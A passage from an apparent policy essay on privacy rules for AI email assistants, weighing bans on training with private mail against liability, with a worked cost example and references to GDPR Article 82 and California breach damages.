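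|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting an account deletes the company's copies | People can try an assistant and correct a mistake cheaply | People can see that refusing works |
| Companies must obey automatic refusals | Stating a preference costs less effort | One refusal has an effect everywhere |
| No training or advertising based on private mail | The user cannot trade away other people's privacy | Nobody has to find a switch |
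| Companies pay for the harm their assistants cause | The price of an assistant reflects its risks | The company has to be careful even if users are not |

The calculus supports a trade only when everyone who bears the risk agrees to it, and users' correspondents have not agreed to have their mail used for training. Supporters of the calculus are likely to find the ban on training the hardest rule to accept, because some users would happily allow it in exchange for a discount. A company could still offer to pay users for training on what they type to the assistant, provided it includes nothing about other people.

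Liability could deal with harms that lawmakers did not anticipate when writing rules. In the earlier example, connecting an inbox gained its user $340 but cost 300 correspondents an expected total of $450. If the assistant's maker had to pay for those losses, it would look for ways to avoid them. Suppose that deleting old attachments from the assistant's index costs $40 per user and halves the correspondents' risk. Their expected loss falls to $225, and the connection produces a net gain of $75 instead of a net loss of $110. The user keeps the assistant and does not have to answer another prompt.

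Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation, but they must prove that they suffered damage and that the company caused it. If a thief gets a correspondent's bank details, the correspondent can rarely tell which of many inboxes they came from. A fixed payment for each person in a leak would remove the need to prove a loss. California's law already provides this for some data breaches, at roughly $100 to $800 a person. Someone would still have to trace the leak to a company, so assistants would have to keep records of what they read and where they sent it, and the law would have to limit how long those records are kept.
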